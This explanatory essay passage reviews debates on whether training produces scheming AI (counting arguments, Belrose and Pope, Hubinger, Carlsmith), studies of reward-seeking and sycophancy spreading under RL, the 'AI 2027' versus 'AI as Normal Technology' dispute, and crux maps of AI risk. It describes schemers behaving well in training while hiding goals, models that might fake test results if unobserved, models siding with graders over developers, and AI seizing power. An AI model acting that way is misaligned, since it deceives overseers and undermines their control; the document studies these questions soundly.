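Suppose a system has to answer yes or no to every input on a list, and training determines its answers to all but two of them. Each of the remaining inputs could get either answer, so four functions fit the training. Only one of them is right on both inputs. If all four are equally likely, the system has a 75% chance of getting at least one input wrong.

Now suppose that training favours functions with short descriptions. The right function follows a simple rule that takes 3 bits (binary digits) to write down. The others take 6 bits each, because they need a list of exceptions. If each function gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, then

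$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{2^{-3}}{2^{-3} + 3 \times 2^{-6}} = \frac{8}{11} \approx 0.73$$

The chance of failure has dropped from 75% to 27%, although three of the four functions are still wrong.

The results of the two weightings differ more when there are more untested inputs. With ten of them, 1,023 of the 1,024 functions are wrong somewhere, so equal weights give the right one a chance of about 0.1%. But each extra arbitrary answer takes an extra bit to write down, so the wrong functions now take 14 bits each, while the right one still takes 3. Weighting by length therefore gives the right one a chance of about 67%, because the weight of each wrong function falls nearly as fast as the number of them grows.

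However, a preference for simplicity can make the right function less likely than it is under equal weights. If one of the wrong functions takes 3 bits and the right one takes 6, then in the case with two untested inputs the right one has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%. So someone who accepts that training favours simple solutions still has to ask whether the intended solution is among the simplest.

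### Would neural networks always overfit?

Belrose and Pope (2024) objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about ordinary machine learning. A network overfits if it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. To do well on new examples, it must compute a fairly specific function, but a network that overfits can do almost anything on them. There are therefore more ways to overfit than to generalise, so the counting argument implies that training should nearly always produce a network that overfits.

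Their example is the addition of four-digit numbers, which has 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on only 992 pairs. The number of functions that fit all 992 has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these functions give wrong answers for most other pairs. The network nevertheless learned to add pairs outside its training data. A counting argument also suggests that wider networks should generalise worse, since they can compute more functions, but in practice they usually generalise better.

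Networks can compute functions that fit the training examples but fail on new ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by training networks with an extra reward for failing on new examples. These networks were nearly perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Many had parameters quite close to those of a network that ordinary training had found, which scored 98.5% on new examples. Ordinary training found this good solution despite the bad ones all around it, which is strong evidence that training is not equally likely to find every function that fits the training examples.

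Belrose and Pope blame the counting argument's failure on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule's results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" gives every event a 50% chance. They conclude that the counting argument gives no reason to expect scheming, and they put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

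Rejecting the principle of indifference isn't enough to support that figure. It means we can't expect schemers just because they are numerous, but it doesn't show that training avoids them. The essay gives some reasons to think it does. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Scheming also seems to take long chains of if-then reasoning, which are difficult for shallow networks, and the essay describes modern deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones. These arguments are better than counting because they concern what training favours. But they also seem to imply that training is unlikely to produce a system that can write a long proof or spot a single wrong character in a program, and current systems do both.

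One commenter objected that this argument relies on hindsight. Networks now generalise well because people worked out how to train them, and before that work an observer would have been right to expect overfitting. Nobody yet has comparable techniques for preventing scheming. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks networks generalise well without deliberate work on training, though it also gives some hope that people could find techniques to prevent scheming.

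The essay also pointed out that counting possible goals means assuming a system's goal is a separate item, like the destination in a car's navigation system, that could be replaced while everything else kept working. Carlsmith had noted that some analyses of scheming treat a "goal slot" as cleanly separable from the machinery that pursues the goal. Belrose and Pope think that goals are only a way of describing patterns in behaviour, and that networks will not develop such a slot because so much flexibility is inefficient.

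They imagine a hospital planning system that has a language model propose many plans for an operation, then picks the plan that a classifier rates least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. They argue that if the system searched through vastly more plans, it would find ones that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers to cancel all future surgery. So a system can search hard for a high score on an explicit objective without pursuing it in cunning ways.

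Belrose and Pope also discuss an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection can't distinguish a frog that aims at flies from one that aims at small black dots, since both catch the same flies in a pond where the dots are nearly always flies. They reply that there is no precise inner goal to distinguish, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter. But it matters a great deal which description fits if someone flicks black pellets at the frog, and pessimists about alignment worry about how AI systems will behave in similarly unfamiliar situations.

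### Counting programs instead

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, accepted that networks generalise but disagreed about where the overfitting argument goes wrong. He argued that one should count programs rather than functions. His example was fitting a rule to some points that lie on a line. There are countless ways to memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere, but there are also many ways to learn the line, because anyone can take the shortest program that draws it and add comments or code that does nothing. In his view, the overfitting argument's mistake is to count all these programs as only one way to learn the line.

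This reply gives a possible source for the weights in the toy case. Consider all programs that are 20 bits long. A function that needs 3 bits leaves 17 to fill with junk, which can be done in 131,072 ways, while a function that needs 6 bits leaves 14, which can be filled in 16,384 ways. The shorter function therefore has eight times as many programs, the same ratio used above. Someone who treats all programs as equally likely will find simple functions more likely, and can keep counting without predicting that everything overfits. In neural networks, the counterparts of programs are settings of the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and many settings compute the same function.

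A critic answered that a draft of the essay had made the same diagnosis. Hubinger said his arguments had always been about parameter settings. The critic quoted a talk in which Hubinger seemed to count kinds of goals instead, and Hubinger said he had been explaining the argument at a high level. He also said he would be happy to count over the parameter settings of real networks, but that nobody understands them well enough to do it properly. The other side replied that this was basically their position too.

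Belrose and Pope exposed the assumption of equal weights over functions, and Hubinger made explicit what he thought one should count. They still disagreed about what to do without the real weighting. Hubinger used stand-ins that are easier to analyse, such as a program's length or limits on its computation. One of the essay's authors denied that program length was the proper framework for neural networks. Carlsmith had made a related complaint in his report, that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what the word means and how training is supposed to select for it.

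Later on the same page, Steven Byrnes replied to a reviewer who had praised the essay's point about overfitting and thought that a proper argument should favour simple goals instead of picking goals at random from a huge list. Byrnes said the two amount to the same thing, because "the goal is" followed by whatever is in memory is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness". A random goal can therefore be simple to specify, even though any particular random goal is not. The reviewer cut the essay's rating from +9 to +1 and admitted to silently assuming that training penalises programs for running slowly as well as for being long. A penalty on running time would favour honesty to some extent, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling. Byrnes accepted this but thought the effect might be tiny.

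The reviewer still wondered why the pessimists' argument didn't rule out things that deep learning already does. Companies used examples in English to train language models to follow instructions, and the models follow instructions in other languages too. In a video game studied by Langosco and colleagues, a system learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end. It had learned a simpler rule than the intended one, as in the unfavourable version of the toy case. But moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem, although astronomically many strange rules would have fitted the new episodes as well.

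Byrnes thought that examples like the coin game were a poor guide, because the system in it could not scheme. A clever schemer would collect the coin wherever the designers put it, so moving the coin would not reveal its goal. He agreed that if scheming is ruled out for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence for doom. The disagreement now depends partly on whether a system's goals settle before it is capable of deception. If they do, varied training examples can correct them, as they did in the coin game. If it learns to scheme first, good performance is much weaker evidence of its goals.

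### How exact do the motives have to be?

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to counting in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online resources explain that an AI would steer towards something other than what it was trained to steer towards because "there are many ways to perform well in training." *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises the book for not laying out its premises cleanly. In his essay on how human-like safe AI motives need to be, Carlsmith thinks one background premise is that the motives have to be exactly right.

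He accepts this premise for very powerful AIs that pursue long-term outcomes as hard as they can, and grants that if such an AI's values were slightly off, the result could be worthless by human standards. But he doesn't think anyone needs to build such a system. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and the important motives for this are about actions rather than outcomes. A person who won't lie, for example, considers whether her next sentence is a lie, and would refuse to tell one now even if it would save her from telling five later. An AI could refuse to do dangerous things reliably enough even if its reasons were strange, just as image classifiers are useful even though they make errors no human would make on pictures designed to fool them.

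In the toy case, this is like a wrong answer on one of the two untested inputs being harmless. Two of the four functions are then acceptable, so even equal weights give a 50% chance of getting one of them. Carlsmith counts more of the possibilities as acceptable without saying anything about how training weights them.

He also offers some evidence on the weighting. Evolution could not have given early humans a desire for genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness are from human writing before developers begin to shape their motives, so those concepts are more likely to guide their behaviour. He also accuses pessimists of counting only the evidence that favours their view. If the hostile outbursts of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 were evidence that alignment is hard, then the lack of more such episodes is evidence that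 it is easier. He is right that both should count, though they need not be equally strong evidence, just as Ben could learn much more from a failed test than from a passed one.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI with many different preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, so it will always want more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that this would give the AI some reason to take over the world, but not necessarily enough reason. Its reluctance to break rules and its fear of what would happen if it failed could outweigh the benefit. The argument works only if taking over has almost no downside for the AI. He doubts this is true of the moderately advanced systems he hopes to use for research on aligning their successors.

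Carlsmith expects the book's answer to be that the kind of generalisation that matters most differs in important ways from the kind people see today. Developers can correct a model that handles an unfamiliar request badly, but they can't safely rehearse the first time a model really could seize power, and Yudkowsky thinks they may get only one attempt. In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, a defender of the book's answer also addressed the idea of a larger target, writing that even if developers want only deference or a willingness to accept correction, no analysis of how networks learn shows that training will produce it.

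This reply points to a real gap, which Carlsmith doesn't claim to have closed. He admits that an AI that refuses to lie might find a way to take power without lying, and that relying on strange motives in systems smarter than humans "seems extremely dangerous". His disagreement with the book is mainly about how much weight to give the record of today's models. More success of the same sort will hardly matter to someone who thinks the dangerous situations are different in kind from those that models already handle well.

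### Measuring what training favours

Researchers have begun to investigate the weighting directly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient features as a driver of the agents' later behaviour. Experiments like this can't show what a far more capable system would want, but they let researchers observe which solutions training finds instead of guessing.

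In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations introduced a mathematical framework called trait selection decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. They use it to study why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning (RL) and which pressures are responsible. Most arguments about this are qualitative, and the researchers hope that measuring the pressures will give people who disagree a common way to test those arguments. They checked the framework against several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what earns reward and doing that.

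A separate paper from the previous month shows how mathematics can describe the spread of a trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, start with the average level of some trait, T, in a model's responses. Each response has a score s for how strongly it shows the trait. A training update multiplies the probability of each response by some factor ω, which is above 1 for responses that become more likely and below 1 for the others. The change in the trait is then

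$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait changes from one generation to the next. The first term is the covariance between ω and s, which is positive when the update tends to raise the probability of responses that have the trait. The second term measures changes in the score of a given response. It is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone, such as flattery, because the same text gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it. For example, suppose that 30% of a model's responses are flattering, and an update makes each of those 10% more likely. The flattering share rises to 33%, and the covariance is 0.03, which equals the increase.

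Flattery can spread in this way even if nobody rewards it, as long as it tends to occur in responses that earn reward for something else. In a simulation, Soubki and colleagues rewarded only the quality of an action. A trait that had no effect on the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. They also trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included another person's suggested answer. They rewarded only correct answers, and varied how often the suggestion was right from 10% to 90% of the time. They measured sycophancy by changing a wrong suggestion and recording how far the model's answers moved towards it. Over 100 updates, the measured changes closely matched those calculated from the equation.

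The equation holds for any trait and any update, so the match mainly shows that researchers can estimate its terms from samples. They also need the updated model to calculate ω, so the equation by itself can account for past changes but can't predict which goals a future training run will favour.

Suppose that a schemer and an honest system would give the same answers throughout training. Rewarding those answers would not favour either of them, so the result would depend on the tendencies present at the start and on side effects of the updates. The number of goals a schemer could have would matter only if it affected one of these. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies how much the starting point matters, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which tendencies with an early lead extend it.

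An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, supports the prediction about varied training. A skill that helps in only one environment has to be learned there, while reasoning about reward can help in all of them. If training is varied enough, such reasoning can come to dominate in the toy model even if it is very rare at the start. Multiplying the variety of training by a roughly constant factor can offset each tenfold cut in the reasoning's initial probability. A pessimist who relies on this result does not need to claim that bad goals are numerous, because a single strategy could win by being useful in many environments.

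Reward-seeking is different from cheating. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) defines reward-seeking as reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting on it, and reward-hacking as earning high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. A model that considers faking the results of a software test, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. Its behaviour is fine, but might change if the model came to believe that nobody was checking.

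The evidence on whether real training makes models seek reward is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run. They had taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and the later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), by a participant in a training course, applied the same approach to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the original result. But if both results are right, how training weights possible goals depends on the details of the particular run, and nobody can work that out by counting goals in the abstract.

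## Capabilities: "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

How much harm a misaligned system could do depends on how capable it is and how much people let it do. "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology", both published in April 2025, became the best-known statements of opposite views about this. Their authors follow the same research and agree about much of it. They have debated each other repeatedly, sometimes explicitly to find their cruxes.

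### What each side predicted

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, predict that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. Their detailed scenario, based partly on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. By March 2027, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, which AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines as a system that does the best human coder's job on AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. OpenBrain then hands most of its research to AI systems, and progress reaches ten times the human pace. According to a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, by the end of 2027 there is a misaligned superintelligence, a system much better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. *AI 2027* also has a more hopeful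 ending, in which the developers slow down.

Twelve days later, by coincidence, the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal technologies, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. A better method has little effect until somebody turns it into a product, people start using the product and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

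These predictions lead to very different views of how much alignment matters. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, write that controlling AI without aligning it is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". *AI 2027* predicts that other controls will fail as systems become more and more superhuman, so a great deal depends on getting alignment right. Two people could agree completely about how training shapes a system's goals and still disagree about how much alignment matters.

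### The assumptions underneath

*AI 2027* treats capability as a single progression in which a superhuman coder leads to a superhuman AI researcher, which leads to a system better than top experts at nearly everything. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that the *AI 2027* forecasting model treats the last step as just another milestone of AI research.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan distinguished AI that improves itself, AI with a humanlike mind, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that none of these implies any of the others. He compared them to the islands of Hawaii, which explorers can call by one name from far away but must tell apart as they get closer.

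He also thinks that extra intelligence often brings little extra power. No system could forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic, and he believes that a surprising number of tasks have similar limits. In most other tasks, he argues, people are limited by their learning and tools rather than their brains, and AI is one of those tools.

This difference caused a misunderstanding. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution on the African savannah never selected for accuracy in forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think humans reached the limit. He was thinking of the limits of the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor meant that a trained team with fairly simple software could already extract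 nearly all the information in the available data.

The two sides also disagree about whether AI research can speed itself up without being slowed by the outside world. The *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long people working only on software would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI, then adjusts for how much AI speeds them up. If people would need 20 months and AI makes progress ten times as fast, the step takes two months. The forecast assumes no increase in the computing power used for training, so the acceleration comes from better software. Narayanan and Kapoor think the most important bottlenecks are outside the laboratory. A drug that an AI system designs in an afternoon still has to go through clinical trials, which can involve thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years.

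Finally, they disagree about whether capability or adoption sets the pace of change. Narayanan's example is the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains took about 40 years because they depended on new layouts, training and labour laws. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes this comparison, first challenging the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

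People disagree even about how fast AI is being adopted now. Enthusiasts point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a product is different from changing how one works. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also noticed that each side was becoming more certain as evidence came in.

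### What they agree on

In July 2025, authors from both sides attended a two-day workshop and looked for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who also attended, then brought the group together to write down what they agreed on. Their statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), has eleven points.

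The authors thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would beat human experts on all the benchmarks, or standard tests, that leading companies were then reporting. They also would not be very surprised if AI systems still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet.

Both sides also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They wanted independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers, and they opposed giving current systems control of nuclear weapons or government decisions. They agreed that a rapid acceleration of AI research would be dangerous if it happened in secret, but they disagree about whether such an acceleration is likely.

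Two of the points concern "strong AGI", which both sides define as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans. They agree that AI will broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would not be one if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. The remaining dispute is about whether that will happen. *AI 2027* predicts that it probably will, with AI taking over AI research along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building strong AGI would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace.

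### Did they find a double crux?

The claim that strong AGI will arrive within a decade is a double crux. The two sides disagree about it, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if it proves true, and the *AI 2027* authors accept that AI will be roughly normal until strong AGI arrives.

But the claim comes close to restating the original dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the world to change slowly partly because people can move to new tasks when machines take over their old ones. Strong AGI would, by definition, move to the new tasks at least as well as people could. Whether it will arrive soon is therefore much the same question as whether AI will soon stop being normal. The answer may also be hard to check. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AGI a property of a system together with its environment, and think people might not know that somebody had built it, even afterward.

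Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, is an obvious candidate for a deeper crux. Alexander treated it as a crux, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that it was "not a crux for us". They thought AI could improve its own design and still face all the bottlenecks outside the laboratory. But they admitted that they would be more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened, which makes it a strong consideration in Lewis's sense.

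A conditional claim works better: if AI automates AI research, strong AGI will follow within a few years, without first needing long experience of the outside world. The two sides disagree about this claim, and it captures what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by external bottlenecks. The fast route to superintelligence in *AI 2027* depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, could accept it and keep their conclusion unless they also expected AI to automate AI research soon. In 2025 they did not expect that, so the claim was a crux only for *AI 2027*.

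One reader of the joint statement similarly described the dispute as one between internal capability and external bottlenecks, and asked what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The statement had left this open, though both sides said they were working on measurements that could tell their two futures apart.

### What changed in 2026

The *AI 2027* forecasts moved later and then earlier. They cover several milestones, so the rows below are not all directly comparable.

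| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo), 2031 (Eli Lifland) and 2031 (Thomas Larsen) |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | Medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033, in the same order |
| April 2026 | AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | AI that a company would rather keep than all its human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
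| November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a central estimate. A note added later explains that 2027 had been the authors' single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later.

They also revised assumptions behind the dates. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original model had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress during the scenario's first year had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But coding agents then improved faster than the group expected, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their forecasts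 earlier.

Until then, the group had relied mainly on the length of the coding tasks that AI systems could complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they looked for alternatives because nobody knew what task length would correspond to full automation, and people disagreed strongly about whether the trend would keep steepening. The group's preferred measure became how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

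On 10 November 2026, people from both sides published new statements. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of their 2025 scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

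They now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They want an industry-wide pause because they think companies are not on track to align such a system. Their new forecast is hard to reconcile with the joint statement, in which they agreed, "though only barely", that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

The other statement came from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They describe the debate with two questions, whether someone takes AI's power to transform society seriously and whether they take the obstacles to its effects seriously. They answer yes to both. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will matter more. In their view, people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle ignore the second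 question, while those who want to protect existing institutions from AI tend to neglect the first.

They now take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

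Narayanan had already revised his position that summer. In 2025, he and Kapoor had written that their framework would hold even if AI improved itself, and that researchers were nowhere close to achieving this. In his conference talk, he said that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, and that companies could achieve this in the laboratory. He still denied that superintelligence would follow. He also pointed out that "recursive self-improvement" could mean a program that tries thousands of small changes and keeps the ones that work, or one that replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world.

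Both sides now consider automated AI research a serious possibility, so they have come closer to sharing the conditional crux. METR's finding does not show whether the conditional is true. As Tadepalli observes, it concerns how much AI helps with AI research, so it gives someone who expects progress to stall between automated AI research and general superintelligence no reason to be less confident of that.

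Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more computing power for experiments, which also speeds up progress. He had earlier used the figure that AI made the researchers seven times faster, but he now thinks this is implausible because he calculates that Anthropic would then rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best AI models, and from their answers he calculates a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. This objection matters mainly to people who are undecided about whether AI will automate AI research.

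### More code, but few more releases

One finding about software development can fit both "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology". In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of code changes developers saved by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with agents that work alongside a programmer, and 180% with agents that work on their own. But according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer teaches, developers who used AI started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

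Demirer and colleagues explain this by weak links. Human work limits the whole process, and extra AI effort is a poor substitute for it. Narayanan gives a similar account. He divides software development into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something that people can rely on, and he estimates that writing was only about a third of the work. A 180% increase means that writing goes 2.8 times as fast. If everything else takes as long as before, total output is multiplied by

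$$\frac{1}{\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{1}{2.8}} \approx 1.27$$

That is an increase of 27%, close to the 30% that the researchers found. The match is partly luck, because the one-third is a rough estimate and saved changes are an imperfect measure of how fast people write code. But the calculation shows how strong the limit could be, since output would rise by only 50% even if writing code took no time.

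*AI 2027* is consistent with all of this. Both sides agreed in the joint statement that when AI automates one part of a process, something else becomes the bottleneck. Unlike *AI as Normal Technology*, *AI 2027* predicts that AI will soon take over the other parts. If AI only doubled the speed of deciding and delivering, the same calculation would give an output increase of about 120%. Both sides would have expected a gap between code and releases at this stage, so finding one should hardly change either side's confidence.

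The two pictures do imply different futures. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, further gains in writing code will add little to releases, and even less to what people use, until firms have reorganised around the new tools. Narayanan thinks this will take decades, and that deciding what to build and delivering it may even take up more human time as writing code gets easier. If *AI 2027* is right, releases and use should catch up within a few years, probably first at the AI companies, which would use their strongest systems on their own research. Forecasters also disagree about how fast the wider world would then change.

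Another jump in the amount of code would be consistent with both predictions. If the releases and use of ordinary firms' software rose several-fold without people spending more time on deciding and delivering, that would count heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor. If releases were still up by only about 30% in 2028, that would count against the dates in *AI 2027*, but its defenders could answer that the AI companies had not yet automated their research.

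The conditional crux needs a different observation. Suppose a company's AI systems take over its research entirely. If its next systems soon excel at open-ended work in fields such as law and medicine, without years of practice there, Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong about external bottlenecks. If several years pass and the systems still need that practice, *AI 2027* is wrong about the ladder. But its authors want developers to pause before any company reaches this point, because they think the experiment itself could be catastrophic. An earlier, weaker test is to repeat the trials in which AI agents write research papers. The results would favour Narayanan and Kapoor if the agents keep improving on checkable tasks while experts keep rejecting their papers. They would favour *AI 2027* if the papers improve too, without special training in open-ended research.

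## Maps of the whole debate: the Cottier–Shah diagram and the MTAIR model

A crux map is a diagram or model that shows which hypotheses in a debate support, undermine or depend on which others. It covers many disputes at once, whereas Ngo, Byrnes and the two sides of the "AI 2027" debate each looked for the assumptions behind one. If two people marked their answers on the same map, they could see where their views diverge and which of their other disagreements follow from that.

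### The Cottier–Shah diagram

Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, the researcher who had questioned Demski about MIRI's agenda, published such a map in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019). It has boxes for hypotheses, arguments, catastrophe scenarios and approaches to making AI safe. The fifteen hypotheses are questions that Cottier and Shah considered both important and controversial. They include the following:

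- Will the first AGI behave like a single agent pursuing a goal?
- Do AI systems turn into rational agents as their abilities grow, however people built them?
- Will capabilities jump suddenly, either on the way to AGI or after it?
- Will current machine-learning methods scale up to AGI?
- Do people need a much deeper understanding of intelligence to build an aligned AI?
- Could small problems add up to a catastrophe because fixing each one never seems worth the cost?

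The arrows between boxes stand for "flows of evidence or soft relations, not absolute logical implications". Some are labelled "Yes", "No" or "Defer", with a short reason. Cottier and Shah warn readers not to follow an arrow blindly, because a reader may disagree with the reason.

Cottier and Shah gave no box to premises that seemed uncontroversial among AI safety researchers, although they called these premises important. They name four examples. One is that people will use AI where a mistake could be catastrophic. The others have technical names:

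- Orthogonality is the claim that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal.
- Complexity of value is the claim that no short description captures everything people care about.
- Goodhart's Curse is the tendency of a system that searches hard for high scores on an imperfect measure to find the cases where the measure is wrong.

One path through the diagram leads from a belief about agents to a research agenda. Suppose someone thinks the first AGI will be a goal-directed agent. If its developers block one harmful plan, such an agent will look for the nearest unblocked one, and it may have reasons to deceive them in the meantime. A catastrophic failure could therefore be very hard to notice in advance. Someone who accepts this will want something close to a proof that the system is aligned. If they also think such a proof requires a much deeper understanding of intelligence,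 they will favour foundational research of the kind MIRI did.

People can leave this path at several points. Someone who doubts that AGI will be an agent may instead expect comprehensive AI services, a large collection of specialised systems that together can do what a superintelligence could, and hope to correct mistakes as they appear. Others think the concept of agency is still too vague to answer the question and prefer to defer it. Someone who expects agents may still think that a corrigible one would help its overseers find and repair small errors in its alignment, making a near-proof unnecessary.

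On this path, Cottier and Shah give two separate reasons for choosing foundational research like MIRI's. A researcher may doubt that current methods will reach AGI, or may think that alignment needs deep insights even if current methods do get there. Progress in machine learning since 2019 has greatly weakened the first reason but hardly affects the second. Two people who worked on the same agenda in 2019 could therefore reasonably disagree about it now.

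One reader soon pointed out that the diagram had no box for when AGI will arrive, and none for whether AI developers will be careful by default. The reader thought the second omission mattered because plans to correct mistakes along the way depend on people correcting them. Cottier agreed that this was a crux. Another reader asked why an arrow ran from agent-like AI to humans losing out economically. The diagram was meant to expose unstated reasoning, but Cottier had kept no detailed note of the reason for this arrow and, after a few months, could no longer be certain of it. Cottier offered a reconstruction. Cottier also left out a weaker connection because it did not fit the diagram's "clutter budget".

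### Turning the diagram into a model

Cottier then joined a larger team, led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander, that set out to turn the diagram into software. The team presented a preliminary version in a series of eight posts, Manheim's *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (2021), then published a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

In the MTAIR model, an arrow from A to B means that learning about A should change one's estimate of B, whether or not A causes B. Many boxes contain smaller maps. The model runs from technical developments, such as cheaper hardware, through the arrival of high-level machine intelligence to two kinds of disaster. In one, a misaligned system or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. In the other, people gradually lose control.

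The team planned to enter probabilities from experts, which users could replace with their own. The software would draw a random answer to every question according to those probabilities, repeat this many times, and count how often each disaster followed. A funder could change one input, such as the speed of hardware progress, and see whether a line of safety research became more or less valuable.

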